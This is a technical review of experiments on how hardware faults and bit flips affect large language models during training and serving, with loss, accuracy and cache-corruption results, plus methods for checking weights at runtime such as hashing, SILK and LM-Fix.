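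## Experiments on what faults do to a model in training

Counts from production systems show how often hardware errors occur, but an operator who finds an error seldom knows how the model would have turned out without it. Researchers can find out by training the same model twice, once with a fault and once without, and comparing the results.

### Fifteen faulty machines

Ma, Pei, Lausen and Karypis made this comparison on real defective hardware in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 nodes (servers with several AI chips each) that had failed its tests for silent data corruption. The paper doesn't name the provider, but three of the four researchers work at Amazon. Some nodes were healthy at first and began failing the tests after use in training.

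The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both at once. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so any difference had to come from the fault.

Errors build up, which makes it hard to see how much harm each one does. In the first experiment, the researchers therefore compared the two nodes after every submodule (the attention or feed-forward part of a layer) and overwrote the faulty node's result with the healthy one's, so every submodule started from correct inputs. In the second, they let errors build up for one training step, compared the gradients, and copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty node before the next step. In the last set of experiments, they corrected nothing. The layers were similar to those of Llama 3 8B, with 16 in the first experiment and 32 in the second.

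Twelve of the 15 nodes made errors at the submodule level. In the forward pass, when the model computes its output, 2.9% of the numbers from the attention submodules were wrong on the worst node and 0.5% on the second worst. On the other ten, fewer than one in 60,000 was wrong. The errors came in bursts, and at the worst moment on one node they averaged 119 times the correct value.

The gradients suffered much less. In the worst step on the worst node, the error was 5.1% as large as the true gradient, and on 12 of the nodes it never reached 2%. (Both sizes are L2 norms, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)

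The submodule figures are probably too low, because pausing to compare results leaves the chips less busy and can suppress the fault. One node rarely made errors under the submodule comparison but had wrong gradients at every step when the researchers compared only once per step.

### The same loss with different weights

When the researchers let a model train on each faulty node without correction, its loss stayed nearly identical to the healthy node's, but its weights drifted steadily away from the healthy node's weights. One node made no errors for the first 450 steps, so its weights matched the healthy node's exactly until then. Afterwards they diverged quickly.

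Most nodes drifted at a similar rate, although some made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the paths apart. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) supports this with experiments on healthy hardware. Extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and this sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. A model whose weights drift after a disturbance therefore isn't necessarily worse.

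To test for actual harm, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions and compared its answers with those of the model from the healthy node. They also repeated the healthy run with the training data in a different order to see how much the answers change without any fault. The table gives results for CosmosQA (reading comprehension) and MathQA (mathematical word problems).

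| Training run | CosmosQA accuracy | CosmosQA answers that differ | MathQA accuracy | MathQA answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy node | 90.8% | – | 37.2% | – |
| Healthy node, different data order | 89.5% | 6.7% | 38.8% | 56.8% |
| 14 faulty nodes | 89.7–90.8% | 0–6.2% | 34.5–38.6% | 0–42.2% |
| Node 6 | 0% | 100% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

On 14 nodes, the faults changed the answers less than reshuffling the data did. On Node 6, the loss spiked near the end of the CosmosQA run, and the resulting model was useless. The loss also spiked on two other nodes, but midway through, and training recovered. On MathQA, Node 6 produced a normal model. A fault's effect therefore also depends on the task and on when the error occurs.

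### From a wrong gradient to every copy of the weights

A single wrong number can have such different effects because it passes through several stages before it changes a weight.

The GPUs average their gradients, so an error *e* on one of *N* GPUs changes the average by *e*/*N*. With 1,000 GPUs, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.001. But flipping the top exponent bit of a small BF16 number multiplies it by 2^128, and the error is still huge after being divided by 1,000.

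Every GPU then receives the same average and makes the same wrong update. The copies of the model still match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, adds a memory of past steps. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight:

*m* = *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* = *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

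*w*(new) = *w* − *η*(*m*/(√*v* + *ε*) + *λw*).

Here *m* is a running average of the gradient, *v* is a running average of its square, *ε* prevents division by zero, and *λ* slowly shrinks the weight. The equations omit a correction for the first few steps. Common settings are *β*₁ = 0.9 and *β*₂ = 0.999, so *v* averages over many more steps than *m*.

Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 0.01. Then *m* and √*v* are both 0.01, and the weight moves by about *η* per step. In one step, an error makes the averaged gradient 1, which raises *m* to 0.109 and √*v* to 0.033, so the weight moves by 3.3*η*. All later gradients are correct, but the weight keeps moving too fast for about 14 steps, until *m* has mostly recovered. After that it moves too slowly, because *v* is still inflated. Fifty steps after the error it moves by about 0.32*η* per step, and after 1,000 steps by only 0.46*η*.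 A checkpoint saved during this period contains *m* and *v*, so restarting from it brings back the distorted values.

Training programs usually limit this damage by clipping. If the norm of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold such as 1, the program scales every entry down by the same factor. If one entry is enormous, this shrinks the others to nearly zero, so that step's data barely affects the other weights. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao describe a worse case in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, in which the norm overflows to infinity. The scaling factor then becomes zero, and so do all the gradients. The optimizer moves every weight in the old direction stored in *m*, and the work that all the cluster's GPUs did in that step is lost.

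### Learning rate, timing and model size

Three of the four researchers behind the experiment with 15 nodes later studied when such faults do the most harm. They used 12 faulty nodes and trained a 24-layer model for 5,000 steps.

At a learning rate of 0.0005, the final loss on the worst faulty node was only 0.17% higher than on the healthy node. At 0.005, the final loss was more than 0.5% higher on five nodes, and training on one node diverged, meaning the loss rose and didn't come back down. But of the three rates tested, 0.005 gave the best result on healthy hardware, so a developer would have good reason to choose it. Raising *β*₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 at the lower learning rate noticeably worsened the final loss on six nodes, by up to 3.1%.

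Much of the harm came early in training. When the researchers trained on a healthy node for the first 2,000 steps before moving to the faulty ones, the higher learning rate caused almost no damage, at most 0.05%. But with a different combination of *η* and *β*₂, five nodes did noticeably worse even after 3,000 steps on a healthy node.

Unexpectedly, one node trained the standard model without errors but produced NaN values when it trained a wider one. The researchers suggest that the wider model loads the chips more heavily or produces more extreme numbers. Skipping the steps with NaN values didn't stop the run from diverging after 1,500 steps. A node that passes a short test with a small model can therefore still cause a larger model's training to fail.

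They also tried limiting each gradient entry separately. A fixed limit tight enough to prevent divergence raised the loss on healthy hardware by 2.2%. A limit that adapted to each weight's recent gradients raised it less, but neither limit prevented the NaN values.

### Errors injected into matrix multiplication

Researchers can't choose where a real faulty chip makes its errors, so Altenbernd and colleagues wrote a tool that flips a chosen bit in a number just before a GPU multiplies it and restores the bit afterwards. They trained Llama-style models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, using BF16 and a single GPU.

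In the smallest model, with faults in one step out of ten, only flips in exponent bits measurably changed the loss. Flips in the top three exponent bits led to NaN values, and flips in the next two raised the loss.

In one experiment, researchers injected faults into one kind of matrix multiplication at a time. They tested five kinds in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The weights drifted in every run, but nearly all the increases in loss followed faults in the backward pass. Those faults could raise the gradient norm from its usual value of about 2 to as much as 10^19. Faults in the forward pass sometimes produced extremely large attention scores, but the effect passed quickly.

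The damage also depended on how often the fault occurred. For a sensitive backward multiplication, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 with faults in every step, 4.77 with one faulty step in ten, and 4.33 with one in 100. With one in 1,000 it was 4.30, the same as without faults.

Since harmful errors enter through the optimizer, the team built a detector that watches the size of its updates. For each group of weights, the program calculates the root mean square of the changes that the optimizer is making, and it records the largest result as *R*. It raises an alarm at step *t* if

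|*R*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁| > *μ*/(*α*√Δ*G*),

where *μ* is the average change in *R* during the first phase of training, Δ*G* is the increase in the gradient norm since the last step, and *α* sets the sensitivity. A jump in the gradient norm lowers the threshold, so a smaller change in *R* is enough to set off the alarm. The program then repeats the step. If the new *R* differs, the first result was probably corrupt.

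To test the detector, the researchers injected a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps, into the two most sensitive multiplications. The table gives the loss after 10,000 steps.

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. The detector slowed training by about 1%. However, the team switched off the faults during repeated steps, so every repeat succeeded, whereas a defective chip could fail again.

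### Permanent defects in a simulated chip

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) derived their errors from the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU instead of flipping random bits. They simulated permanent defects in the circuits and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. While training GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million weights, they replayed the patterns that escape the chip's own error detection. In each of 7,664 runs, one of 16 GPUs was faulty. The probability that its defect caused an error in a given step ranged from 0.001 to 1.

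Up to a probability of 0.01, the final perplexity was indistinguishable from the normal value of 28.54. Damage appeared at probabilities of 0.05 and above. Even at a probability of 1, the median FP16 run ended at a perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5% ended above 192. Faults that began earlier in training did more harm, as they did on the real nodes.

The outcome depended on the number format. These are the results for the smaller model, including FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format:

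| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 protects best against unnoticed damage but is the format most prone to interruptions, so Tyagi and colleagues' ranking of it as the most resilient holds only for runs that finish. They attribute the crashes in BF16 and FP8 to the formats' narrow range, but this can't be right for BF16, whose range is far wider than FP16's.

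A standard safeguard skips any training step in which the loss becomes NaN or infinite. It prevented many FP16 runs from crashing, but it can't detect wrong numbers that remain finite. In some runs the loss converged to too high a value without ever becoming NaN, and in others it followed the normal curve while the weights drifted.

Some models with near-normal perplexity also scored lower than fault-free ones on two language tests, filling in missing words in children's books and working out what a pronoun refers to. This is the best evidence that a model can be harmed even when its loss is normal, but it is weak because the paper reports how much perplexity varies between fault-free runs and not how much the test scores vary.

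The study also found that errors in the forward pass did serious damage, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues found them mostly harmless. But Altenbernd's team flipped one bit in the inputs to a multiplication, while the H100 patterns could corrupt a whole block of its outputs. Errors made directly in the gradients of the weights did little harm in the H100 study, which the team attributes to the optimizer's running averages and to averaging across the 16 GPUs. Errors made earlier in the computation are averaged too, but by then they may have spread through several layers and reached many more gradients.

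### Large errors that fade and small ones that last

A fault that makes the loss jump isn't necessarily the most harmful. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both the largest rise in loss during a run and the rise that remained at the end. They injected errors into one component at a time in two models, with 124 million and 135 million weights. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers.

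In the forward pass, the difference comes from how attention sets how much each token draws on the others. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the other tokens' keys to get each one's share, then outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

A wrong value in attention can be enormous, and it goes straight into the output. The loss jumps, but normalisation (the rescaling of numbers between layers) and later correct updates gradually remove the effect. Errors in the feed-forward part behave in the same way. A wrong query or key can change only how much each value contributes, so the output remains an average of ordinary values and the loss barely moves. Yet query and key errors left the largest difference in loss at the end of the run. Xia and colleagues explain that the model attends to the wrong tokens during the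 faulty step, and that the resulting weight changes affect later training. They didn't test those weight changes separately, so their measurements support the pattern better than the explanation.

The lasting effects may also be small. The runs covered only 800 to 950 steps, and very small effects were detectable because the final loss of fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005. In the matrix-multiplication study, fault-free runs from different starting weights varied by about 0.006, so effects this small could easily have gone unnoticed there.

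In the backward pass, the size of the gradients mattered more than the component. BF16 stores the exponent of a gradient of 2^−20, about one millionth, as 107, or 01101011. The bit worth 16 is 0, and flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. If the program first multiplies the loss by 2^15, all gradients grow by the same factor and the stored exponent becomes 122, or 01111010. The bit worth 16 is then 1, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller. The program divides the gradients by 2^15 before the update, so the scaling doesn't change the update when there is no fault. With the fault, the weight loses one contribution, which is much less harmful than receiving a huge one. Scaling the loss doesn't help with the top exponent bit, which is 0 for every number below 2.

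TrainSDC combines this scaling with two checks in the forward pass. It computes queries and keys twice and compares the size of layer outputs across GPUs. The team tested it on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, trained from random weights on about 100 million tokens. Without TrainSDC, errors in ten numbers at a time raised Llama's perplexity by 4.04, and errors in 100,000 made training break down. With TrainSDC, perplexity changed by close to zero in the first case and by 0.17 in the second. TrainSDC slowed training by 1.7% on Llama and 6.8% on Qwen.

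TrainSDC's developers also tested the detector from the matrix-multiplication study. It worked better on the large errors, leaving Llama's perplexity 1.25 too high, compared with 2.49 for the small ones. The comparison between the detectors favours TrainSDC because its developers designed it for exactly the kind of fault they injected.

### What real machines and injected faults can establish

The experiments on real nodes need no assumptions about what a fault looks like, but they cover only a few machines, all of which had failed a provider's tests. They leave out chips whose faults the tests miss, which are the ones that stay in service. Each model also trained entirely on one faulty node. In a large cluster, that node would be one of many, and averaging across nodes would dilute most of its errors.

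Injection lets researchers repeat the same fault thousands of times and vary one condition, but the results hold only if real faults resemble the injected ones, and they may not. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on matrix multiplication and could not reliably detect the real nodes' errors. Altenbernd's team, which injects errors only in the matrix units, takes this as a sign that those faults lay elsewhere. ByteDance, however, traced some of its faults to matrix hardware. The H100 simulation has the best physical basis, but its researchers still had to assume how often a defect produces an error.

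The injected errors were also often much larger than real ones. The worst real node disturbed the gradient by 5%, while injected faults raised the gradient's norm by many orders of magnitude. Errors that large do occur in production, as in Meta's two-trillion-parameter model, but far less often than in the injection studies. Altenbernd's team calls its fault rates stress tests for this reason.

These studies measured loss, perplexity, changes in the weights, and scores or agreement on ordinary language tasks. None measured safety-relevant behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, or took a model damaged in pretraining through the later training that teaches it to refuse. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) measured security and alignment in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, but they damaged the weights of models that had already been trained.

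The closest evidence on whether faults in training change refusals is the MathQA result, in which faulty nodes changed up to 42% of a model's answers with little change in accuracy. Refusals could change in the same way without affecting the loss. Reshuffling the data changed even more answers, so an experiment on refusals would also need runs with reshuffled data to tell the effect of a fault from ordinary variation between training runs.

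## Fault injection into models that are answering users

After training ends, a model's weights are no longer updated, so miscalculations can't get into them, but updates also can't repair a damaged weight. An attacker can search for a single bit flip that ruins a model, but accidental faults hit bits at random, and most random flips do no measurable harm.

### Three ways of injecting random faults

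Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, injecting over 13 million faults (*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*). Each time, they flipped one or two random bits in a number the model had just computed, or two random bits in a stored weight. They left out single flips in memory because ECC would repair them. After each answer, they restored the original value.

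Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per trial, in either a weight or an activation, and varied when the fault occurred as the model generated its answer.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers that hold the inputs to individual GPU instructions. Some of those instructions calculate memory addresses instead of model values, so the flips can also crash the program.

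| Study | Models | Number formats | Tasks | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Mainly Llama, Qwen and Falcon, 7 to 8 billion weights | Mainly 16-bit, some 4-, 8- and 32-bit | 9 | Over 13 million |
| Huang and colleagues | Phi, DeepSeek and Gemma, 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights | Mainly FP16 | 13 | 10 per question in each setting |
| Chai and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights | 32-bit registers | 6 | 4,000 per model in the main experiment |

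### How often a fault changes the answer

Across Sun and colleagues' tests, faults lowered scores by an average of 2.3% relative to the undamaged model. The largest drop was 13.1%, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems after bit flips in a weight. Huang and colleagues found drops of up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice reasoning and 5.01 points on mathematics and programming.

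In Chai and colleagues' experiment, a single fault had no effect on the output in 78.3% of runs. Most of the other runs crashed. The team found 200 silent changes to the output in a set of 3,000 runs per model, or about 1% of faults if 200 is the total for all six models. With eight faults per run, 85.6% of runs went wrong, almost exactly the rate that eight independent faults would produce.

These averages combine bits with very different effects. In Huang and colleagues' tests on BoolQ, a flip in the top exponent bit lowered Phi's score by 21 points. One random flip in 16 hits that bit, so it alone would lower the average score by 1.3 points. Random flips at the same stage lowered the score by an average of 1.3 points, so the other 15 bits account for almost none of the loss. Chai and colleagues found the same pattern in 32-bit registers. On Llama 3.2, flipping the top exponent bit silently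 changed the output in 24.2% of runs, about 96 times the rate for low-order bits.

Only Sun and colleagues counted nonsense separately from fluent wrong answers, in their tests on GSM8K. After two bit flips in a weight, 13.3% of outputs contained repeated or meaningless text, compared with about 1% after a computation fault. These figures seem to be for Qwen, since computation faults produced nonsense in fewer than 0.1% of Falcon's outputs. Two random flips in a 16-bit number have a 12.5% chance of including the top exponent bit. This is close to 13.3%, so nearly every flip of that bit in one of Qwen's weights may have produced nonsense.

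In the other cases, most of the wrong answers were fluent. But the study doesn't show how many of these the faults caused, because it counts every incorrect final answer as corrupted, even if the undamaged model would also have got it wrong. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the faults' effect. Falcon's score fell by 9.4% after bit flips in a weight, although it produced less nonsense than Qwen, so more of its loss must have come from fluent mistakes.

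Defective chips produce a different mix of errors. In the gate-level simulations of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, about half of all corrupted numbers became zero, and only 1% became infinite or NaN. Exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits. Experiments that flip all bits equally often may therefore exaggerate the damage from each wrong number. But these experiments change one number at a time, whereas a defect in a GPU's control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of one processing unit's output.

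### Why most errors fade and a few spread

Each number that a layer computes is a sum of thousands of products, so one slightly wrong weight hardly changes it. On multiple-choice questions, a small shift in the scores also usually leaves the same option with the highest score.

Normalization limits larger errors. A common version divides every number in a token's representation by their root mean square. Suppose the representation has 4,096 numbers of about size 1. If one of them becomes 10, the root mean square rises to 1.01 and the others shrink by about 1%. If one becomes a million, normalization reduces it to 64 but shrinks the others to about 0.00006. The model then loses nearly all the information in the representation about that token. A flip in the top exponent bit can easily produce a number this large.

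Whether the damage stays with one token depends on where the error is. A layer multiplies a table *X*, which has one row per token, by a table of weights *W*:

*Y* = *XW*.

A wrong number in the weight matrix *W* affects a whole column of the output *Y*, and so every token, whereas a wrong number in *Y* affects one token at first and reaches others only later, through attention. Sun and colleagues traced both kinds of fault through Llama-style layers and use this difference to explain why weight faults did more harm.

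When an error occurs near the end of the network, fewer layers remain to correct it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell most when faults occurred in the last three or four layers, though on Phi the extra loss was only one or two points. Chai and colleagues found that the final step, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for the next token, was the most sensitive component in all six models.

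Integer formats avoid the extreme values that a flipped exponent bit can produce in a floating-point weight. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B compressed to 4 and 8 bits kept nearly all of their accuracy after two bits were flipped in a weight. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes protecting the exponent bits of floating-point models and fine-tuning the models to correct errors.

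### Routers and long answers

In a mixture-of-experts model, a fault in a router can send a token to the wrong experts even if the experts are intact. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits at a time in the routers of such a model while it translated German. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials, and the translation changed in 47.4% of those, or 37% of all trials. The average translation score fell by only 2.1%, so the new translations must often have been about as good as the old ones.

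The two teams disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models tolerate weight faults better on multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues found smaller losses than in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. On science questions, the mixture-of-experts model lost 0.7 points and the dense model lost 1.4. They point out that most experts are idle at any moment, so many damaged weights don't get used. Sun and colleagues found slightly larger losses than in a dense model, and argue that the error spreads to all tokens and then disturbs the routers in later layers. The results don't establish a general rule, because each team tested only one mixture-of-experts model, the two models came from different families, and Sun's team flipped two bits while Huang's flipped one.

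An error can also spread through the text the model writes. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step of a calculation, and every later step used the wrong result. Huang and colleagues injected faults at different points in a single mathematics answer. Accuracy barely changed at most points, but it fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suspect that the tokens at those two points carried numbers or logical steps that the rest of the answer needed.

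Writing out the reasoning can also help a model recover. When computation faults occurred only during the reasoning, Qwen and Falcon still reached the right answer about as often as without faults. Faults in a weight lowered accuracy to around 90% of normal, because the weight was still wrong when the model wrote its final answer. Even so, faults harmed both models less than when they answered without reasoning.

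### One flip in a shared cache

Several users may share part of the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier text. Many services put the same instructions at the start of every conversation. With prefix caching, the server processes these instructions once, keeps the results in GPU memory in blocks of 16 tokens, and reuses them for every request that begins with the same text. The popular serving program vLLM does this by default.

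In an April 2026 study, Yamamoto and Matsuura examined what happens if one bit in these shared blocks flips. They ran Qwen3-8B in BF16 with instructions about 100 tokens long and sent between 2 and 32 requests at once. The model always chose the most probable next token, so any change in an answer had to come from the flip. The table groups their 2,400 trials by the bit they flipped. A trial counts as a collapse if every answer changed and had almost nothing in common with the original.

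| Bit flipped | No answer changed | At least one changed, no collapse | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction bits | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Five lowest exponent bits | 10% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Second- and third-highest exponent bits | 7% | 77% | 16% |
| Top exponent bit | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| Sign bit | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| All | 14% | 79% | 7% |

On average, a flip changed 45% of the answers to requests that shared the damaged block. In a further experiment on two models, the researchers flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests in sequence, and repeated this 240 times. Between 32% and 100% of the answers changed, depending on the bit and the model, and the last requests were affected about as often as the first. The effect lasts because the server never writes to a finished block again and keeps popular blocks in memory.

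A changed answer isn't necessarily worse. In one case, the model gave "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as a second example of an atom's name, which is just as good. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a number by less than 1%, yet it altered 20% of answers. Healthy hardware can also produce small differences. When the server discarded a block and recomputed it, some of the bits changed. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how similar the answers were to the originals, but not whether they were correct. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice science questions and found that a random flip in the KV cache lowered it by only 0.2 to 0.8 points.

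The study still matters for safety testing because the model's weights stay intact, so a checksum of them would match. An evaluator whose prompts began differently would also see normal behaviour. In 120 trials, requests that didn't use the damaged block got exactly the same answers as before. Companies often put safety rules in the shared instructions, and nobody has tested whether a bit flip there makes a model less likely to follow them.

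An accidental flip is unlikely to hit the six shared blocks in the experiment, which took up about 14 megabytes, compared with roughly 16 gigabytes for the weights. Instructions of 10,000 tokens would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, so they would be more likely to be hit. The maintainers of vLLM declined a patch that the researchers had proposed, because they did not consider a deliberate attack plausible in current deployments.

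### How many harmful flips to expect

The expected number of harmful memory errors per model copy per year is

*H* = *r* × *h*,

where *r* is the yearly number of memory errors per copy that get past ECC, and *h* is the share of them that do harm.

A rough value for *h* follows from the experiments. Suppose an accident caused the same kind of error as the silent one in the GPUThor attack, with four wrong bits among eight 16-bit weights. Those weights have 128 bits in total, eight of them top exponent bits. The chance of hitting at least one of those eight is

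*h* = 1 − (120 × 119 × 118 × 117)/(128 × 127 × 126 × 125) ≈ 0.23.

This assumes that the four errors are at random positions in the data, that all the weights are smaller than 2, and that a flip does harm if and only if it hits a weight's top exponent bit. Real errors may cluster, and flips of other bits sometimes do harm too. Under the same assumptions, a single random flip on a GPU without ECC would have a one-in-16 chance of doing harm.

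There seems to be no published value for *r*, the rate of memory errors that escape ECC on GPUs serving language models. ZenML's summary of Meta's work gives one silent fault per thousand devices and one cosmic-ray error per million devices, but no time period, so neither figure gives a yearly rate. If one model copy in 1,000 had such an error each year, *H* would be 0.00023, or about two harmful errors a year among 10,000 copies.

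The rate of faulty arithmetic is easier to estimate, because companies have published incident counts from training. Meta's and ByteDance's figures correspond to one incident per 1.5 to 3.5 million GPU-hours. A model copy that runs on eight GPUs all year uses about 70,000 GPU-hours, so it would have an incident once every 21 to 50 years. A service with 10,000 copies would have 200 to 470 incidents a year. This estimate assumes that GPUs fail as often in serving as in training and that each incident affects one copy. It also counts only detected faults. An incident usually involves a defective chip that may produce many wrong numbers, so the share *h* does not apply.

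Memory errors could cause this many harmful events only if, each year, between 9% and 20% of model copies had an error that escaped ECC. Nobody can rule that out without a measured *r*, but it would be a very high rate for hardware with ECC.

### Few reports from serving fleets

Reports that cover serving give few numbers. Meta (2025) describes three detection systems that run across its fleet and discusses silent errors in both training and inference. One system, Hardware Sentinel, looks for unusual behaviour without running special tests, and Meta reports that it outperforms testing-based methods by 41%. That figure covers many kinds of hardware and doesn't measure how often a model in service gave wrong answers.

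The lack of reports is weak evidence that such errors are rare. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, describes the difficulty of measuring rates of silent corruption as "how to measure the silence?" Engineers also have no loss curve to watch when a model is serving users, and they can't compare its copies as they can in training because the copies answer different questions.

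Operators can't reliably detect silent errors by running the same request twice, because the answers often differ even on healthy machines. Most methods for catching these errors rely on exact comparison, as tianpan.co's *silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026) explains, but language models usually generate words partly at random. Even without this randomness, adding numbers in a different order can change the result.

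Overall quality figures would not reveal a single faulty machine. Suppose a service has 1,000 copies of a model that normally gets 10% of questions wrong, and a fault raises the error rate of one copy to 15%. The overall rate rises to 10.005%. Users of that copy see more mistakes, but each one looks like an ordinary language model mistake.

Software bugs produce similar symptoms. *Ekka* (2026), a study of silent errors in serving software, collected 90 cases from the public records of vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program. An engineer investigating a strange answer therefore has good reason to suspect the software first. Repeating the request may not reveal a faulty GPU, because the second attempt will often run on a different GPU and give a normal answer.

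## Tests of methods for checking a model while it runs

Repeating a request seldom exposes a faulty machine, but operators have more direct checks. Some compare the stored weights with a known good copy, while others check the model's results. A check can run once before the model enters service or continuously while it is in service.

### What a signed hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same checksum. The developer hashes the model file and signs the result, so anyone who loads the file can check it for changes.

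Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL (1.6 billion weights, 8.6 gigabytes) takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Their GPU program was up to 269 times as fast. It splits the weights into 8-kilobyte blocks, hashes many blocks at once, and then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. Because it hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory, it also catches changes made on the way there. However, a bit flip in memory after loading leaves the file and its signature valid, so checking them again would not reveal it.

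Many people run open models in a quantized form, with the weights compressed to about 4 bits each. A third party usually does the compressing, and the developer's signature covers only the original file, not the compressed one. The third party can sign the new file, but that proves only who made it. To show that the file is a faithful conversion, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get the same bits.

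Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most downloaded collections of .gguf files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because the format has no field for the software environment. The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four collections that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published details alone. After they supplied two missing details, the number format of each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of eight compressed files matched exactly.

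A comparison that tolerates rounding differences would be much weaker. Liu and Tsai found that small changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as rounding. That is 14 million weights in a model with seven billion, while some bit-flip attacks need to change only one.

### Reading the weights again

To catch later changes, the server has to keep checking the copy in GPU memory. *SilentStriker* (2025), which describes a bit-flip attack on language models, calls scanning billions of weights "prohibitively expensive". On a data-centre GPU, the reading itself is cheap. Seventy billion 16-bit weights fill 140 gigabytes, and at 3 terabytes per second one reading takes

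140 / 3,000 ≈ 0.047 seconds.

Reading all the weights once a minute takes 0.08% of the time. A model that uses all its weights for every token already reads them each time it generates a token, so the check adds about as much memory traffic as generating one more token per minute.

Computing the hash takes longer. The 269-fold speedup was for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. If the 26 seconds were also for SHA3, the GPU hashed 8.6 gigabytes in about 0.1 seconds, or 89 gigabytes per second. At that speed, 140 gigabytes would take 1.6 seconds, which is 2.6% of each minute. A model of this size normally runs on several GPUs, and four of them hashing their shares at once would take about 0.4 seconds.

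Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe an Intel Labs framework that hashes models of about one gigabyte to more than 100 gigabytes on the GPU. They report that verifying a 100-gigabyte model takes seconds instead of minutes. They also report a speed of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean less than 0.1 seconds for the whole model. The figure in seconds may include moving the data to the GPU, which takes about three seconds at the 32 gigabytes per second they quote for the connection.

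The framework is meant to allow continuous monitoring, and one example command repeats the check every 30 seconds. However, the code printed in the paper hashes data it has just read from the model file, so repeating it would miss a flip in GPU memory. A useful runtime check has to hash the copy the model is using.

Regularly comparing the weights with reference values would catch every changed weight, even harmless ones, but only after a delay. With one check a minute, a bad weight stays in use for 30 seconds on average, and users have already received the answers produced in that time. The check also can't detect a GPU that multiplies correct weights wrongly, or errors in the KV cache, whose contents depend on the conversation and so have no reference values fixed in advance.

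An operator could also reload the weights regularly without checking them. At 32 gigabytes per second, loading 140 gigabytes takes 4.4 seconds, or 0.12% of an hour. This would repair a flip in memory, but nobody would know it had happened.

### Checking every read in hardware

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SILK*, propose a circuit that checks low-precision weights each time a chip reads them from outside memory. It needs almost no extra storage because most of the check is hidden in the weights themselves. In the 4-bit version, a program takes 512 weights at a time and changes some of their lowest bits until they satisfy

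*Hz* = *c*,

where *z* is the list of the 512 lowest bits, *H* is a secret table of zeros and ones, and *c* is a 36-bit value. The arithmetic keeps only whether each sum is odd or even. A secret key determines *c* from the other bits of the group and from the groups before it.

When the chip reads the group, it recomputes *c* and tests the equation. A random change has about a one in 69 billion chance of passing. An attacker who studies the checks might have a better chance, so the chip waits for at least one more group to pass before it uses the weights. It also withholds its results until a longer check confirms the whole segment of 32 groups.

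SILK's changes to the lowest bits raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. In a simulation of the circuit, reading all the weights of a half-billion-parameter model took 0.41% longer. SILK also protects activations and the KV cache stored in memory outside the chip. It assumes that the chip's own arithmetic is correct, and it excludes physical attacks. Operators can't add it to existing GPUs.

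### A test input with a known result

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a software check that needs no new hardware. After each answer, the software runs the model on a fixed text and compares the numbers from its last layer with a stored reference. If any number differs, the software treats the model as damaged and withholds the answer. It then tries to reconstruct the original weights from a small amount of spare data, which is over 100 times faster than reloading the model.

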